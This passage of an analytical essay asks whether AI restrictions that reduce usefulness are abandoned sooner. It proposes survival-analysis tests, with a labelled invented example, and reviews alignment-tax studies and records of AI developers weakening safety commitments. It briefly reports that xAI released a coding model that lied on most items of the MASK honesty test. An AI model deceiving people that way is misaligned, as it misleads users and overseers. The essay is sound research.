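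A developer can also measure beforehand how much a restriction reduces usefulness, for example by recording how many minutes a day users spend on approval prompts, or how much more customers will pay for a version without them. An observer who writes these figures down before the outcome is known can't adjust them afterwards to fit it. The measurements also have to be about the people who could remove the restriction.

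### What each version risks

The statistical version is the most useful because it is the most open to refutation. It predicts that restrictions fall more often or sooner the more they reduce usefulness. One restriction that lasted despite greatly reducing usefulness wouldn't refute it. But if, in a large and fairly chosen group, the restrictions that reduced usefulness most lasted as long as those that reduced it least, that would be strong evidence against it.

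Few observations could count against the tendency version. People who lose something of value because of a restriction nearly always have some reason to want it removed, so the claim that somebody has an incentive to remove it is close to true by definition. The claim is more informative if "somebody" must be a person who can remove the restriction. It is then probably true of most limits that developers place on their own products, since the developer both sets the limit and loses the sales. It is false of some other limits, such as some rules that drug regulators enforce.

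Earman and Roberts point out that a tendency can also be present without being dominant. We can know that usefulness pushes against a restriction without knowing how hard it pushes compared with the law, the fear of accidents or the company's own staff.

Taken literally, the universal version is false, because some restrictions end without being abandoned. Its defenders presumably intend a broader version, which no finite record could refute. If they add a deadline of less than fifty years, the ethics boards are a counterexample. They can choose a longer deadline, but the claim is then less useful to anyone deciding what to do now, since a restriction that will fail in 2150 may be well worth having in 2027.

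### From "always pushes" to "always wins"

The versions of the claim cause the most harm when people mix them up. Suppose a hospital is considering a rule that a doctor must confirm every diagnosis an AI system makes. A manager says the rule is pointless because usefulness eventually defeats such rules. When asked for evidence, he mentions the programmers who switched off their approval prompts, the Pentagon's demands on Anthropic, and the biologists who complained about Fable 5's safeguards.

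All of this supports the tendency version. The manager uses it to support the universal version, which he needs to dismiss the rule without looking at its details. But some of his own examples don't fit the universal version. The programmers got rid of their prompts, but Anthropic hasn't given in to the Pentagon, and most professional biologists were still waiting for access months after they complained.

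Evidence of pressure against a restriction doesn't show whether the restriction will fall or hold. If a hundred restrictions all annoyed the people subject to them, and thirty fell while seventy held, an investigator would find complaints in all hundred cases. Collecting those complaints wouldn't help the investigator predict which thirty would fall.

The manager can also retreat to a weaker claim. If somebody points out that the ethics boards have lasted, he can say he only meant that drug companies would always want to weaken them. That is surely true, but it is no longer a reason to reject the hospital's rule. The defender in the 2023 discussion faced a milder version of this problem. People had kept trying to build agents, which was good evidence that they would go on trying, but it couldn't show that every limit on agents would fail.

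Watkins allowed that untestable doctrines may still be good guides to research. A scientist who believes that every event has a cause will keep looking for causes after others have given up, and will sometimes find one. The universal version can help the people designing the hospital's rule in the same way. It would lead them to ask who would gain from removing the confirmation step, how much time the step takes, and whether a hurried doctor could click through it without reading. They might then require confirmation only for serious diagnoses, or give doctors more time for it.

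## What version of the claim could be tested, and how?

A researcher could test the statistical version by following many restrictions from the day each one begins and checking whether those that reduce usefulness most are the first to end. The researcher would have to make most of the difficult decisions before any of the restrictions ends.

### Starting at the beginning

A sample of restrictions that have already fallen, or that people are fighting over, would exaggerate how often restrictions fall. A sample of those in force today would understate it, because the short-lived ones would be missing.

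Studies of American government agencies show how much the choice of sample can matter. Kaufman (1976) compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973 and found that only 27 of 421 had ended. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that this sample missed any agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973. Lewis instead listed agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62% had ended by 1997. Kaufman also covered only agencies in executive departments, which may be more durable, so the missing agencies may not explain the whole gap.

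A researcher could list every limit in an AI product's default settings, usage policy and safety documents on the day of its release. The list would include the many limits that never make the news, such as a chatbot's refusal to look up a private person's home address. It would still leave out restrictions that developers thought too burdensome to adopt. A burdensome restriction that a developer adopts anyway probably has determined supporters, so the test may understate the effect of usefulness pressure.

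### Measuring the cost in advance

A researcher can run the same system with and without a restriction and compare how many tasks it completes or how many harmless requests it refuses. The researcher can also record users' time and what customers will pay.

Researchers already make this comparison for safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. They call the resulting loss of performance the "alignment tax" or "safety tax". Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax on reasoning as

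*T* = max(0, *J*₀ − *J*₁)

where *J*₀ is the model's average score on tasks such as mathematics and programming before safety training, and *J*₁ is its score afterwards. A study of restrictions should use the plain difference, *J*₀ − *J*₁. The formula above turns every improvement into zero, and a restriction that makes a product better ought to have a negative cost.

Safety training can make a model much worse at reasoning. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of training a reasoning model on 1,000 examples of harmful questions with safe responses. Before this training, the model averaged 63.4% on three reasoning benchmarks and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful test questions. Training on examples with short, immediate refusals cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but reasoning accuracy fell to 32.5%. Training on examples with long reasoning before the answer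 left accuracy at 56.3%, but the model still answered 30.8% of the questions harmfully.

To Huang and colleagues, the trade-off seemed unavoidable with this way of training. A 2025 review, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, found that methods for reducing the tax still left a slight loss. Sun and colleagues have since reported a method that effectively eliminates it. At each training step, they calculate one adjustment that would make the model safer and another that would improve its reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety adjustment that would harm reasoning. In tests on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, safety improved without a loss of general reasoning ability.

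Other losses also depend on the training method. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured how often a model gives essentially the same answer every time a question is repeated. When this happens, it is harder to judge the model's confidence by asking several times. It happened on 4.0% of questions with one training recipe and 0.5% with another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on evaluating language models, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that safety always reduces usefulness.

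These differences would help the test because the same refusal rule may reduce usefulness much more for one developer than for another, while guarding against the same danger. A researcher can then see which developer drops the rule first. But a limit that greatly reduced usefulness in 2025 may barely reduce it a year later, so the researcher has to measure the loss again each year and use it to predict what happens in the next.

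Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to a developer's incentives. A developer whose model loses seven points in mathematics may lose no customers if they mostly use it to write emails. Outsiders usually can't test a commercial model as it was before safety training without the developer's help.

### What counts as falling?

The researcher should write the rules for classifying outcomes before the study begins and then leave them alone. These would fit the cases described so far:

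| Outcome | Rule | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abandoned | The limit has gone, or no longer limits anything, and nothing replaced it | OpenAI's ban on military use |
| Substituted | A less burdensome limit now guards against the same harm | Claude Code's approval prompts |
| Standing | The limit is still in force, perhaps in a stricter form | Anthropic's two limits on military use |
| Observation ended | The product closed with the limit in force | A discontinued chatbot |

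Real cases are often harder to classify. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, used to commit the company to pause training if it could not meet its own safety requirements. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) reports that Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. But *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of changes to such policies, classified the pause rule as weakened, because Anthropic still promised to delay development if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Whether the change counts as abandonment or substitution depends on whether this narrower promise guards against the same harm.

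A restriction's end can be just as hard to date. In August 2025 xAI set a rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher writes, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, on the grounds that the rule didn't apply to a model made for coding. Zhu's comparison of the two texts shows that by June 2026 xAI had replaced the number with a general standard of acceptable risk. The study's rules therefore have to specify whether to date the limit's end by what xAI did, which gives August 2025, or by what it wrote, which gives June 2026.

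The people who classify the outcomes shouldn't know how much each restriction reduced usefulness. The researcher should also do the analysis twice, once counting only abandonment and once counting substitution as well. If restrictions that reduce usefulness more are replaced more often but abandoned no more often, usefulness pressure makes restrictions less of a limit on usefulness without getting rid of them.

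There must also be a deadline, say five years after each restriction begins.

### Hazard and censoring

By the deadline, some restrictions will have failed and others will still be in place, so we won't know how long the remaining ones will last. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they handle it with *survival analysis*, the statistics of how long things last.

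The central quantity is the *hazard*, the rate at which restrictions fall among those still in force. A researcher can estimate it by dividing the number of restrictions that fell by the number of restriction-years observed. One restriction watched for one year while in force counts as one restriction-year.

A restriction that is still in force when observation stops is *censored*. The researcher knows that it lasted at least three years, for example, but not how much longer it will last. Leaving it out would make restrictions look less durable than they are, and treating it as permanent would make them look more durable. The hazard calculation counts the three years without assuming when the restriction will end. *Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction for medical researchers, explains that the method requires censored cases to have the same prospects as those still under observation.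 That assumption would fail if companies tended to close products whose restrictions were about to end.

Here is an invented example with forty restrictions:

| | Low cost | High cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrictions followed | 20 | 20 |
| Abandoned | 2 | 9 |
| Restriction-years | 58 | 44 |
| Hazard per year | 0.034 | 0.205 |

The costly restrictions fell at about six times the rate of the cheap ones. If a hazard *h* stays constant, the share still standing after *t* years is

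*S*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*)

Half of the restrictions that make a system much less useful would then be gone in 3.4 years, and 13% would remain after ten. Among restrictions that make it only slightly less useful, half would last 20 years, and 71% would remain after ten.

The sixfold difference is very uncertain because there were only eleven abandonments. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3 to 27 times the rate. A study with two equal groups would need about 65 abandonments to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of the hazard.

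### Why eventual failure proves so little

As *t* grows, e^(−*ht*) approaches zero for any constant hazard above zero, so even the less burdensome restrictions in the example are certain to be abandoned eventually. After a century, about 3% of them would be left, and practically none of the more burdensome ones. A historian looking at the list then would find nearly all forty gone and might conclude that usefulness had defeated them.

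Restrictions with a constant hazard all fall eventually, whether the cause is usefulness, a change of government or managers who often rewrite policies, so the fact that they all fell is not evidence for usefulness pressure. The evidence is in the difference between the two rates, which the historian can't see after every restriction has fallen.

The hazard may also fall as a restriction gets older, perhaps because people grow used to it or build their work around it. If the hazard for the costly restrictions started at 0.205 a year and halved every two years, about 55% of them would never fall. Some restrictions would last forever only if the hazard declined fast enough. If it were 0.205/(1 + *t*) after *t* years, every restriction would eventually fall, although about 39% would last a century.

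Hazards do change in practice. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) estimated that American agencies were most at risk about five years after their creation. If AI restrictions followed the same pattern, a two-year study would end before the riskiest period, and a forecast extrapolated from the fifth year would greatly overstate the risk.

Fitting a curve to the data can't prove that every restriction eventually falls, either. Lewis warns that hazard models usually assume that every censored case, meaning one not observed to end, will eventually end. He could not rule out that some agencies would last forever, and noted his estimates might be biased if they did.

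### A precedent in banking

American states used to restrict banks from opening branches, which protected small local banks from larger and more efficient ones. *What Drives Deregulation?* (Kroszner and Strahan, 1999) studied when states lifted these restrictions. Of the 39 states in the study, 36 lifted them between 1970 and 1992, and the other three had not done so by the end of that period.

The timing of deregulation gives some indication of why nearly every state deregulated. States where small banks held a larger share of banking assets took longer. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between states, was associated with a delay of about 4.7 years. States with more small firms acted sooner, by about three years per standard deviation. Small firms depend on banks for loans and tended to gain from deregulation.

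Kroszner and Strahan also tested whether the average interest rate on loans, a rough measure of what the restrictions cost borrowers, predicted when a state would lift them. It did not, although the data began only in 1976. A study of AI restrictions should therefore measure who loses from them and how much influence those people have, as well as the total loss.

### Other reasons why restrictions fall

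Restrictions that greatly reduce a system's usefulness might be dropped sooner than others for reasons unrelated to that loss. A developer may have found a better safeguard, or new evidence may show that the danger is smaller than people thought. The researcher can record test results and accidents as they appear, and check whether these restrictions are still dropped sooner when there was no better safeguard and no such evidence.

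Politics also affects which restrictions survive. Lewis found that political turnover was one of the main reasons agencies ended. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), which covers American laws from 1877 to 2012, reports more repeals when the majority party was united and had returned to power after a long time in the minority. Comparing more and less burdensome restrictions in the same country and year would remove much of this effect, since both would face the same change of government.

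Organisations also change their rules routinely. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its safety framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve months, saying it was aligning the schedule with regulation. Very little revenue can have depended on that change. The study can estimate this routine turnover from its cheap restrictions. In the invented example it is 0.034 a year, which leaves about 0.17 a year of the costly restrictions' hazard to explain.

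Differences in danger could hide a real effect of usefulness pressure. Developers may accept restrictions that make a system much less useful mainly where an accident would be terrible, and then defend them for the same reason. These restrictions would then last longer than they otherwise would, so the researcher should compare restrictions that guard against similar harms.

An experiment would avoid most of these problems for restrictions that users can switch off. The maker of a coding assistant could randomly assign some new users to approve every command and others to approve only destructive ones, then record how long each group kept its setting. This would test only how users behave, since nobody can randomly assign governments or company boards to groups.

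### What would count against the claim?

The researcher should also decide beforehand which results would count against the claim. If a study recorded 65 abandonments and found the same hazard in both groups, the 95% interval for the hazard ratio would run from about 0.6 to 1.6. That would be strong evidence that a large loss of usefulness does not double the risk of abandonment, but it would not rule out a small effect. If restrictions that reduce usefulness a lot clearly outlasted those that reduce it only a little and guard against similar harms, the statistical version of the claim would be false for the kinds of restriction studied.

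The claim would also be weakened if the difference appeared only in years when a new government took office, or only where a better safeguard had just become available.

### The records that exist

The most useful existing dataset is Zhu's. It contains 43 versions of the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers, and Zhu traced individual commitments between successive versions for seven of those developers. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

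Zhu followed 536 earlier commitments, counting a commitment again at each revision. About 43% of them (230) were weakened or removed, so the 75% figure does not mean that 75% of all commitments failed. Roughly as many did not change materially, and most of the 230 were weakened rather than removed. The count excluded five of Anthropic's smaller revisions. Zhu traced one of these separately and found that 56 of 61 commitments had stayed the same.

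Anyone using these records has to compare the texts directly. The developers' own accounts left out 30% of material changes, and for another 34% they named the commitment or the general area without making clear what changed or in which direction. Other people also need to check Zhu's classifications, because the only coders besides Zhu were AI models.

Gallagher's examples come from the Watchtower, which the nonprofit Midas Project runs to track AI companies' policy changes. It can help find and date changes, but a list of notable changes can't replace a sample taken at the start. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) is more systematic but narrower. It covers 74 past versions of privacy policies from 11 companies and 3,463 edits to individual sentences.

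Some users of AI have tightened their own rules on it. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined 92 open-source software projects' policies on contributions made with AI. About half had never changed. Some of the others had become stricter, and one project explicitly forbade AI agents from interacting with its code repository. These projects don't sell AI, and poor AI-written contributions waste their reviewers' time, so a restriction may well make their work easier.

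None of these datasets includes how much of a burden each restriction was. Zhu's could be a starting point if people who had not seen the later versions estimated the burden of each commitment in the earliest ones, such as how long it would delay a release, how much staff time it would take and which sales it would rule out. Some of them would already know that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, so a cleaner test would use commitments that developers make from now on.
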